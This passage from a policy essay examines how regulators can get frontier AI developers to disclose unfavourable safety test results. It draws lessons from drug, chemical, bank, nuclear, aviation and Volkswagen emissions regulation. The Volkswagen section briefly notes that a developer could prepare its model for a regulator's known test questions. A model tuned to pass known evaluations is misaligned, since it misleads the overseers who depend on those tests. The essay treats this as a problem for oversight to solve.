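In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random throughout the state, according to J-PAL.

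Letting a firm choose and pay its outside assessor may therefore bring back the problem that lawmakers wanted disclosure to solve. If the company in the pathogen example can pick its assessor, it will prefer one who readily accepts that the 2.3 was a scoring error, and assessors who want its business will learn to accept such explanations. A regulator that copied Gujarat would have developers pay into a common fund, assign the assessors itself, and have someone else repeat a sample of the assessors' tests.

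Some of this would be harder with AI. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same standard methods, but two honest AI assessors may disagree about whether a novice's plan would work. A bonus for matching the second assessor's result could reward the first for guessing what the second will conclude. AI assessors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. They add that reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with few auditors, but doubt that it is enough without regulatory oversight.

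### Burying the regulator in material

A company can also undermine a disclosure duty by handing over too much information. Coglianese and colleagues note that regulators often have plenty of data from industry but cannot tell which parts are accurate and relevant. Suppose the company files 40,000 pages about its model, with the score sheets behind the 2.3 somewhere in the middle. A reviewer who reads 200 pages a day will need 200 working days, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. A penalty for concealment would not deter this, because the company has disclosed everything.

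A set format makes such a file easier to read. The regulator could require a table with one row for each trial, showing the date, model version, prompting method and result. The 2.3 would then have its own row next to the 1.6, and the regulator could compare the table with those of other developers. But a format does not make the entries true. Gujarat's auditors had to use a standard one, yet 29 per cent of their readings under the old system falsely reported compliance. A format also covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so it should leave room for anything else that might worry a reader.

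A duty to summarise makes the company do the searching. The company might have to list the results that most weaken its conclusion, much as Greenblatt's proposed risk report would include significant evidence on both sides. A summary that left out the 2.3 would be misleading even if the score sheets were in the file, and the company could no longer defend itself by saying it had disclosed everything.

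The regulator can also require a senior executive to sign a statement that the list of trials is complete. An omission then becomes a false statement by a named person. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly made chief executives certify the accuracy of their companies' financial filings, and it increased the penalties for corporate fraud.

Personal penalties can work where fines on the company are too small. An executive who stands to gain $1 million from concealment, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught, must face a loss worth more than $10 million to be deterred. A prison sentence or the end of a career might well be enough.

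If the rules for such a statement don't define a trial, the company can call the one that produced the 2.3 a pilot and leave it out. An executive who has to sign it may also prefer not to ask questions, so the statement should cover what the executive did to find out as well as what he or she knows.

### What employees can add

Even a tidy, signed table may have a row missing. Outsiders can't see that, but an employee who worked on the missing trial can.

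Suppose ten people know about the 2.3, and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the regulator has no other way to find out, a penalty of just over $500 million will outweigh the $200 million gain from concealment. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1 per cent, the chance of detection drops below 10 per cent and the penalty has to be about $2.1 billion, so in this example protecting employees deters concealment about as much as quadrupling the fine.

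Tips from insiders have started large investigations. Coglianese and colleagues recount how a 2003 tip alerted New York's attorney general to possible illegal trading in mutual funds and led to a federal investigation and new rules. Officials investigating tobacco found that most informants, once promised confidentiality, needed little more than an appeal to civic duty.

People who inform on their employer can still expect to lose their job and struggle to find another in the same industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore bars nuclear facilities and their contractors from firing employees who report violations, cutting their pay or otherwise discriminating against them. It also bars employers from settling employment disputes on terms that stop people from talking to the commission.

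Legal protection helps less if a company can retaliate in ways that are hard to prove. Whistleblowers are safer if the company never learns who they are, but it may guess if only ten people could have given the tip. Regulators can reduce this risk by not using a tip until they have confirmed it from another source. If the whistleblower names the trial, regulators also know which records to demand. Those records are better evidence than one person's memory, which may be mistaken or distorted by a grievance.

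Companies can respond by telling fewer people. If only two employees know about the 2.3, and each has a 5 per cent chance of speaking, the chance of detection is back to about 10 per cent. Employees also cannot report the result of a trial the company decided not to run.

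## How other regulators obtain data that only firms hold

For decades, drug regulators have required companies to run trials to produce data that did not yet exist. Regulators of chemicals, banks and nuclear power also depend on facts that only firms hold, and they obtain them in different ways.

An agency could do its own research. Coglianese and colleagues think this should probably be a last resort when firms already have the answer, because repeating the firms' work almost always takes the government more money or time. Government research may also come very late. Chemical companies knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, decades before the government did.

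### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. The company designs and pays for the trials, chooses the doses, and hires the doctors who treat the patients.

The FDA usually learns about a drug trial before it starts, because its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* require a sponsor that intends to test a drug on people to submit an investigational application. This makes a bad result harder to hide, because the agency knows about the trial before there is a result. If AI developers had to register their trials in the same way, the regulator in the pathogen example would have known about the trial and expected its result, which turned out to be 2.3.

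The company hands over its evidence when it applies for permission to sell the drug. The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lists what a new drug application must contain. The company has to supply:

- reports of all the studies it sponsored, including controlled trials that it stopped early or never analysed in detail
- data on each patient in its main trials
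- the individual record of every patient who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blames the drug
- any other relevant information it has obtained, including unpublished papers and experience in other countries
- a list of countries where the drug has left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness

These rules leave the company little room to decide what is relevant. Under a similar rule, the company in the pathogen example could not leave out the 2.3 by calling the trial a pilot or a mistake. It would have to file the result and argue that the scoring was wrong, and officials could check the score sheets.

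The company must also make its application readable by including an index by volume and page and a summary about as detailed as a scientific journal would expect. It has to explain why the drug's benefits exceed its risks, so the agency receives both the company's judgment and the evidence behind it.

The agency's statisticians then use the patient data to repeat the company's analyses and try others. Its laboratories can also test the drug. On request, the company must send enough samples for the agency to run each test in the application three times. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that took part and compare the data the company submitted with patients' original records.

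The agency gets companies to submit complete data partly by delaying reviews. If a company takes more than 30 days to supply data the agency has requested, the agency may extend its review. For a drug that would earn $1 million a day, a three-month extension costs the company about $90 million. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide anything. It can also refuse or withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement about something important.

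American law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets learned from a drug application. The Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of the evidence for drugs it approves, but not the data on individual patients. The public therefore gets an independent verdict and some of the reasoning behind it without the company's full file going to competitors.

This work takes time and many doctors, statisticians and chemists. The agency aims to decide on a standard application for a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting it for review. A new analysis also cannot fix a trial designed to answer the wrong question. The regulations require companies to break down results by sex, age and race, which exposes some gaps, but the company still chooses whom to test. An AI developer that tested its model only with novices would leave a similar gap, no matter how many score sheets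 it filed.

### Chemicals in Europe

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, contains an article entitled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The registration must include safety data, with more tests required for larger quantities. Companies that deal in the same substance normally file together and share the cost of testing. The agency publishes much of the safety information, but companies can ask it to keep certain commercial details confidential.

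The agency checks that each file is complete before registering a substance, but registration does not mean approval, and the agency examines only some files closely enough to see whether the contents meet the legal requirements. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that the agency examined 15,500 registrations between 2009 and 2024, or 23 per cent of the total. For substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, the figure was 34 per cent.

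Many of the files ECHA checked were inadequate. In 2016 it carried out 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). That is a failure rate of about nine in ten, but ECHA chose which files to check, so the rate for all files was probably lower. The German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2020) also found evidence that a substantial share of files fell short. CIRS's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* mentions 13 files from companies that had left a joint registration to file on their own, almost all of which failed.

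CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* explains that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) cannot take a substance off the market for failing a check, and that national authorities must act if the company doesn't supply the missing data. Suppose a test costs €400,000, and a company that skips it has a 23 per cent chance of having to run it later but faces no other penalty. Skipping the test then saves the company €308,000 on average.

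Files also go out of date. The Food Packaging Forum cites a 2019 finding that 55 per cent of companies had no system for updating their registrations and 18 per cent had broken their duty to update them. The agency's latest report on the law again lists late updates and poor data as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). A safety file on an AI model would go out of date much faster than one on an unchanging chemical substance, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards.

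### Chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of obtaining data on the government. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical and include any test data it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites the EPA's estimate that most notices contained no test data of any kind and only about 15 per cent contained health or safety test data.

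Companies had little reason to test new chemicals. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the company would have had to hand over the results. So the agency estimated how toxic a new chemical was by comparing it with similar molecules that had already been tested. These estimates varied in accuracy. According to GAO, a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG found that they were highly accurate for the effects of certain chemicals on rainbow trout, but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on the growth of algae.

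The agency needed more test results to improve its estimates, including results showing that a chemical was harmless. But unless it issued a special rule, companies with a chemical already on the market had to report only evidence of a substantial risk. An AI regulator that collected only alarming results would have a similar problem, because it could not tell how often a test raises false alarms.

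To order tests on an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient. Showing all this was difficult without the data it wanted from the tests. By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when it began its reviews in 1979. GAO's earlier report, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, found that in almost 18 years the EPA had issued regulations to control only nine chemicals.

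The law protected companies' secrets too strongly. About 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. The agency could dispute these claims but lacked the staff to dispute many. It generally could not share the information with state officials, some of whom wanted to warn emergency crews about highly toxic substances in local factories.

Congress reformed the law in 2016. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency used to make a formal decision about risk on only a fifth of new chemicals and let the rest go to market. It must now make that decision for every new chemical before the company can start production. The reform also let the agency order tests without first finding a risk, and required companies to justify most claims that their information is secret.

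It did not make companies test every new chemical in advance. The EPA still asks only for "existing available test data" in a notice. A rule from December 2024 tells companies how much detail to give, but it covers only what they know or can reasonably find out (EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*). The agency does not publish the share of notices that now include toxicity data, so nobody outside can easily tell whether it has risen above 15 per cent. It does publish what happened to the notices it processed between the reform in June 2016 and April 2025:

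| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company may sell without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Company may sell with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Company may not sell, at least until it provides more data | 23 | 1% |
| Company withdrew the notice | 466 | 21% |

A federal appeals court later overturned nine of the 23 refusals.

Because the agency must now decide every case, it has fallen far behind. The GAO reported in 2023 that it typically met the 90-day limit less than 10 per cent of the time. At the start of April 2025 it had 427 notices under review, including 136 that were waiting on the company. It had completed 72 in the previous six months, a rate at which the remaining notices would take about three years. More recently, the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 416 late cases out of 453, including 307 that had been pending for more than a year.

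Companies cause some of the delay by sending information late. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments the agency completed revised earlier ones, for reasons such as a company supplying new information.

The backlog has become an argument for changing the law again. In March 2026 a Senate committee held a hearing on possible reforms to the reviews and on renewing the programme's fees. The fees pay for about a quarter of the programme and were due to expire that September (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026)). In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the act (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026)).

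European regulators thus get data on most substances but issue an official opinion on few of them. US regulators must issue one on every new chemical, often with little data. Lawmakers could make either mistake with AI, by requiring developers to file test results that nobody reads or by making an agency decide whether to approve each model based on whatever tests the developer happened to run.

### Banks

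Bank supervisors examine a business that is already running, and they rely more on access to the bank than on a single large file. A bank must keep accounts and send regular reports on its loans, deposits and capital. American law also lets federal examiners look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, and teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year.

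Bank examiners read loan files and judge for themselves whether borrowers are likely to repay, although supervisors also let large banks measure some risks with their own models. With this access, an examiner doesn't need to know in advance which file to ask for. In the pathogen example, someone reading a committee's minutes might notice a discussion of "the earlier trial" and ask to see its results.

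Lying to bank examiners or obstructing them is a crime, and a bank that files false reports can face penalties for each day it fails to correct them. Examiners can also check what managers say against loan files and what other employees say.

The law protects borrowers as well as banks. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*, an examiner who reveals, without authority, who has borrowed from a bank or what they have pledged as security commits an offence punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Supervisors' reports and ratings are also confidential, and banks generally may not publish them.

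This secrecy makes banks more willing to cooperate, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether the supervisor acts on what it learns. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings about problems at the bank. The public learned this only because the Federal Reserve reviewed its own performance afterwards.

Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court. But a company that shows them to a government agency may lose this protection against everyone else. K&L Gates, a law firm, cites a 2012 federal appeals court decision that took this view, as most courts had.

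Suppose a lawyer for the company in the pathogen example has written a memo about the 2.3, explaining what the scientists found and whether the company should report it. The memo would be very useful to a regulator, but if the company hands it over and someone later uses the model to cause harm, the victims could demand it too. A company that expects to be sued for billions will withhold the memo, even if it doesn't mind the regulator reading it.

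Under a federal statute, an American bank that gives information to its supervisor in the course of supervision keeps any legal privilege to withhold it from others. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that this spares banks from choosing between obeying their supervisors and keeping the privilege. The protection also survives when a banking agency passes the material to another part of the federal government.

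Lawyers disagree about whether a bank has to hand over such material. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can interview a bank's lawyers in full and examine all their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view, citing the Supreme Court's explanation that the privilege exists to encourage clients to be open with their lawyers. If every memo went to the regulator, executives might stop asking their lawyers awkward questions, just as firms may stop running tests if they must publish every result.

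A legislature could copy the bank rule for AI without settling this dispute. Developers could then voluntarily show a memo to the regulator without hurting their position in later lawsuits. Accident victims would lose nothing they would otherwise have had, because without the rule the company would probably have kept the memo from everyone.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per plant. The plant's operator must give them an office and the same access to the site that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

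The operator has to generate a great deal of information. Before it can run a reactor, it must analyse what could go wrong and how the plant would respond. It must then test pumps, valves and other equipment on a schedule and record the results. The resident inspectors watch some of these tests, read the problem reports that workers file each day, and call in specialists when needed.

Section 50.9 of the Commission's regulations requires the information an operator submits to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records the operator must keep but doesn't submit. If an operator finds something with significant implications for public safety, it must notify the Commission within two working days, even if no other rule requires a report.

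Under such a rule, leaving out the 2.3 would be a violation even if every sentence in the company's report were true and the regulator had not asked about other trials. The regulator would still have to discover the omission, and the company could argue that a result it believed to be an error was not material.

Operators must also notify the Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and send a written report on many less serious events within 60 days. The Commission publishes most of these reports so that other operators can learn from them, but it withholds security plans and can withhold trade secrets. An executive order of May 2025 requires the Commission to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, which may change some of these details.

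Inspectors and a duty of completeness do not always work, even together. In late 2001 the Commission, which had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, was worried about cracks there and wanted an early inspection. The operator persuaded it to wait until February 2002, partly by giving it false information about earlier inspections. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission fined the operator $5.45 million in 2005. A year later the operator agreed to pay another $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Commission.

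An operator may also ignore what it knows. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures.

American nuclear regulators can't rely much on liability, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what operators have to pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards and document how they manage risk. The nuclear example supports this only if the cap comes with an inspection system like the nuclear one.

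### What each instrument reaches

The four systems combine five instruments, each of which reaches a different kind of hidden knowledge:

| Instrument | Main examples | Hidden knowledge it reaches | Cost in staff and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the firm | US medicines, EU chemicals | Facts that nobody knows until the firm runs a test | Firms do most of the work. Tests can take years, and products queue if officials must approve each one |
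| Filing of raw data | US medicines | Results that the firm's summary omits or misinterprets | Many specialists. About ten months for a standard drug review |
| Standing access | Banks, nuclear plants | Unwritten knowledge, daily practice, and records nobody would think to ask for | Skilled full-time staff at each large site. Little delay, because the business keeps running |
| Demand powers | Test orders for US chemicals, subpoenas | Particular records or tests that officials already know they need | Few staff for each demand, but long delays if the firm resists |
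| Incident reports | Nuclear plants | Dangers that appear in use | Few staff to receive reports, more to investigate. No delay to the product, but the warning may follow the harm |

The power to demand data is weak on its own. Coglianese and colleagues point out that an agency can use only the powers its legislature has given it. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, had no general power to subpoena tobacco companies when it was writing rules for them. A firm can usually contest a subpoena at several stages, and a determined firm can delay an investigation for a long time. In the pathogen example, the regulator would also have to suspect that the 2.3 figure existed before it could demand it.

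Standing access avoids that difficulty, and it should be affordable because there are few frontier AI developers. The United States has more than 50 nuclear power sites, so two inspectors at each means over 100 people. Five assessors at each of ten AI developers would be 50. It would be harder to find 50 people who understand the work and don't hope for a job at the company they are watching.

The burden of proof determines who suffers when an agency has too few staff. Under the old American chemicals law, a product went to market if officials did nothing, so the public bore the risk. Under the reformed law the company has to wait, which gives it a reason to send better data but also to lobby for weaker reviews. Frontier AI models may be out of date within months, so a three-year backlog like the one for chemicals would amount to a ban. A law that makes developers wait for approval therefore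 has to provide enough reviewers from the start.

In all four systems, firms must provide data because they know more than the regulator. Coglianese and colleagues quote a 1950 Supreme Court judgment, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, on an agency's power to get information from "those who best can give it" and who have most interest in withholding it. Regulators still rely on drug companies to design their own trials and on nuclear operators to run their own plants. Of the four, European chemicals regulation comes closest to letting firms judge their own products, because officials never closely check most registrations. Even there, a company must file the data behind its judgement before it can sell.

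## What happened when informed firms assessed themselves

Some regulators have gone further than European chemicals law and let a firm's own estimate of a risk determine what the firm must do about it. Large European banks have worked under such rules since 2007. Their records show what they reported about a borrower both when the report affected their costs and when it did not.

### Banks that rated their own borrowers

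A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. Regulators set a minimum, and banks often prefer to hold less because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift some of their losses to others. Under the standard approach in Germany, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however safe the company was. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II let banks instead estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital they needed.

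*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the Journal of Finance in 2022) used the German central bank's register of large loans to test these estimates. The new approach required expensive systems, so only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted it, but those 45 made about half of the loans.

The test was possible because supervisors had to approve a bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, which could take up to five years. In the meantime, the bank estimated default risk for all its corporate loans, but the estimates affected its capital only in the approved portfolios. Suppose a toolmaker has borrowed from two banks, and its loan is in an approved portfolio at one but not yet at the other. Both banks are estimating the same risk, since German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. Honest estimates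 might differ, but they shouldn't be consistently lower in approved portfolios, where a low estimate saves the bank money.

For the same borrower in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected required capital than when they didn't. For a typical borrower, correcting the gap would raise required capital from €5.19 per €100 of unsecured lending to between €5.85 and €6.09.

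The averages for 2008 to 2012 show which set of estimates was closer to the truth:

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The same 45 banks produced both columns. Their estimates were slightly too pessimistic when the results had no consequences for them and much too optimistic when the results determined their capital. The gap persisted through the recovery, so the recession doesn't explain it.

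The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the supposedly safer loans were not safer. They charged higher rates on those loans, even for the same company in the same year, and would have had no reason to do so if they had really thought the borrowers were safer. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

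The underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate:

| Bank's estimate | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
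| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. Most of that, €24.4 billion, comes from the first row.

That total probably overstates how much the banks biased their estimates. Even honest estimates contain errors, and sorting loans by estimate puts the ones a bank has accidentally underestimated into the lowest group. Some of the tenfold gap would therefore appear without any bias. Comparing estimates for the same borrower avoids this problem, so the 22 to 29 per cent figure is a better measure of the incentive's effect.

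Banks that were short of capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company than banks with plenty, and the underestimation disappeared in the best-capitalised group. The bias described in the economic models therefore grew when accurate estimates would have cost a firm more, rather than being a fixed trait of the firm.

### Whether the banks meant to do it

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider several other explanations, including a winner's curse. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the bank whose model is most optimistic about it may offer the best terms and win the loan. The loans on a bank's books will then be the ones whose risk it has underestimated, even if nobody deliberately lowered an estimate. This fits the finding that the underestimates came mainly from new loans, but it fits the interest rates less well, since a bank that believed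 its low risk estimates would have charged less.

Rigid rules might also be to blame, because supervisors discouraged banks from overriding their models too often, but the mismatch between capital and losses was larger at banks that had more freedom to set the inputs. Banks might have persuaded supervisors to approve their most flattering models first, but then the older loans should have looked just as bad, and they didn't. Supervisors may have tolerated low estimates to encourage banks to adopt the new approach, though central bankers' later speeches suggest that the results surprised and displeased them.

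Whatever the cause, supervisors had approved every one of these models. They examined each model separately, with too few defaults to prove much, and did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues found the pattern by pooling the loans of 45 banks. An AI regulator that approved each developer's testing method separately could likewise miss a bias that the methods share.

The banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new approach. Supervisors would have noticed that. Behn and colleagues suggest that the banks may instead have left unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, out of the model when making new loans. If so, the skilled, informal judgement that makes a firm's assessment valuable was also the easiest part to distort.

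Behn and colleagues do not conclude that the reform was a mistake overall. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, and some borrowers presumably benefited. Capital may also have followed the relative risk of loans better than a flat €8 did. But the reform was meant to match capital to risk, and the banks ended up holding less capital than regulators had intended against loans that were at least as risky.

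### A floor under the banks' estimates

International regulators responded in 2017 by agreeing to limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) explains the rule, known as the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, once with its own models and once by the standard approach. It must then use its own figure or 72.5 per cent of the standard one, whichever is higher. If its models give 76 and the standard approach gives 140, it must use the floor of 101.5. At a requirement of 8 per cent, the bank needs capital of 8.12, compared with 6.08 without the floor and 11.2 under the standard approach.

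The floor lets a bank assess its own risk but limits what it can gain by shading its estimates to 27.5 per cent of the standard requirement. The regulator needs a crude official method to compare the bank's answer with, but doesn't have to find out the true risk of any loan. Nobody has yet agreed on such a method for the danger of an AI model.

Regulators also tried closer inspection. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed banks' internal models, produced over 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent on the models it reviewed. Arnal and Lannoo say that large differences between banks persisted, and conclude that inspection needs to be backed by a floor. Alexander (2026) reports in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* that a senior French supervisor disagrees and thinks the reviews have already dealt with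 the problem.

One of the earlier studies that led to the floor used a method that AI regulators could copy. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, reported the results of giving 32 large banking groups the same hypothetical loans to assess. The assessments would have put the capital ratios of 22 groups within one percentage point of a 10 per cent benchmark, but the outliers were as much as two points above or below it. Because every group assessed the same loans, differences in the borrowers could not explain the variation.

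By December 2026 the floor was only partly in force, and its future was uncertain:

| | Status of the floor |
|---|---|
| European Union | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions until at least 2032 |
| United Kingdom | Final rules published in January 2026 and due to start in January 2027, with the full floor expected by 2030 |
| United States | No general floor in the March 2026 proposal, which instead removes most internal models for credit risk |

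The British dates come from Eurofi (2026) and the law firm A&O Shearman. In Europe, banks have lobbied for a weaker floor. Wilkes (2026) reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* that Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the French push for relief. The European Commission has promised proposals on the floor, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Berrigan (2026), who heads the financial services department at the Commission, says its banking legislation will come in the first quarter of 2027.

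The American proposal drops the floor but gives banks less room to assess themselves, because it mostly replaces their credit models with standard calculations. The Federal Reserve expected to finalise it in December, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. After almost two decades of experience, the two largest jurisdictions have chosen to cap self-assessment or abolish most of it, though European banks may still regain some of what they lost.

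### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules before an airline can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees make most of these findings on its behalf. The manufacturer chooses and pays these employees. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

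Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX better than anyone at the agency. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots when a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act at low speeds. A single faulty sensor could then trigger it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

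Official reviews of the 737 Max found that important facts had not reached the people who needed them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to the MCAS software, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who approved pilot training did not (Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020)). An international panel found that Boeing never presented MCAS as one complete system and described it in documents so extensive and fragmented that officials struggled to judge whether the design complied (Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019)).

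The agency at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing. Its certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, when some of them first learned how all of it worked (Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020)).

In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. A House of Representatives committee called it inexcusable that Boeing had kept this result to itself, but acknowledged that no rule had required the company to share it. The committee said the case "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement", as quoted in Business Jet Traveler.

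In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. But a draft FAA review found that Boeing had met all the certification requirements, and that both Boeing and the agency had accepted faulty assumptions about how pilots would react (Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*). The House committee saw two crashes of "a compliant airplane" within five months as proof that the system was flawed (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

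In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the agency said they had experienced "undue pressure" (The New Daily (2020)). The agency also did not always act on what it knew. After the first crash, it estimated that MAX aircraft might crash 15 more times if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a new version. A disclosure duty would not have helped with that decision, because the agency already had the estimate.

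Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now give the FAA specified safety-critical information, including the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. They must also report any handling problem they have corrected with software. MCAS fits both descriptions. Manufacturers must keep the FAA informed as they learn more, and the law penalizes those that knowingly break it.

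The act kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer appoints to act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. The agency also can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The reform therefore left most judgements to the manufacturers' employees, who have the knowledge to make them, while ensuring that the agency would see the facts behind the riskiest ones.

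### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen had a duty to disclose. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs an EPA certificate that the car's exhaust meets the limits. The manufacturer runs the tests and submits the results, and the EPA repeats some of the tests. The manufacturer must also list every device or piece of software that alters the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature, and justify any that weakens those controls in normal driving.

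From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars containing software that it left off this list. The official test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

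The EPA's own tests caught nothing because they followed the same published pattern. Repeating tests independently catches false reports, as it did when the engineering colleges retested in Gujarat, but only if the product behaves the same way in the test as in use. The agency should have been alert to this, since seven truck-engine makers had settled claims in 1998 that they used similar software. An AI developer that knew which questions a regulator would ask its model could similarly prepare the model for them.

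People outside government exposed the cars without looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to show European regulators that this was possible. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 drove three cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

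The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled about half a million cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after California and the EPA made clear they would not certify its next diesels until it explained the results. The affair eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

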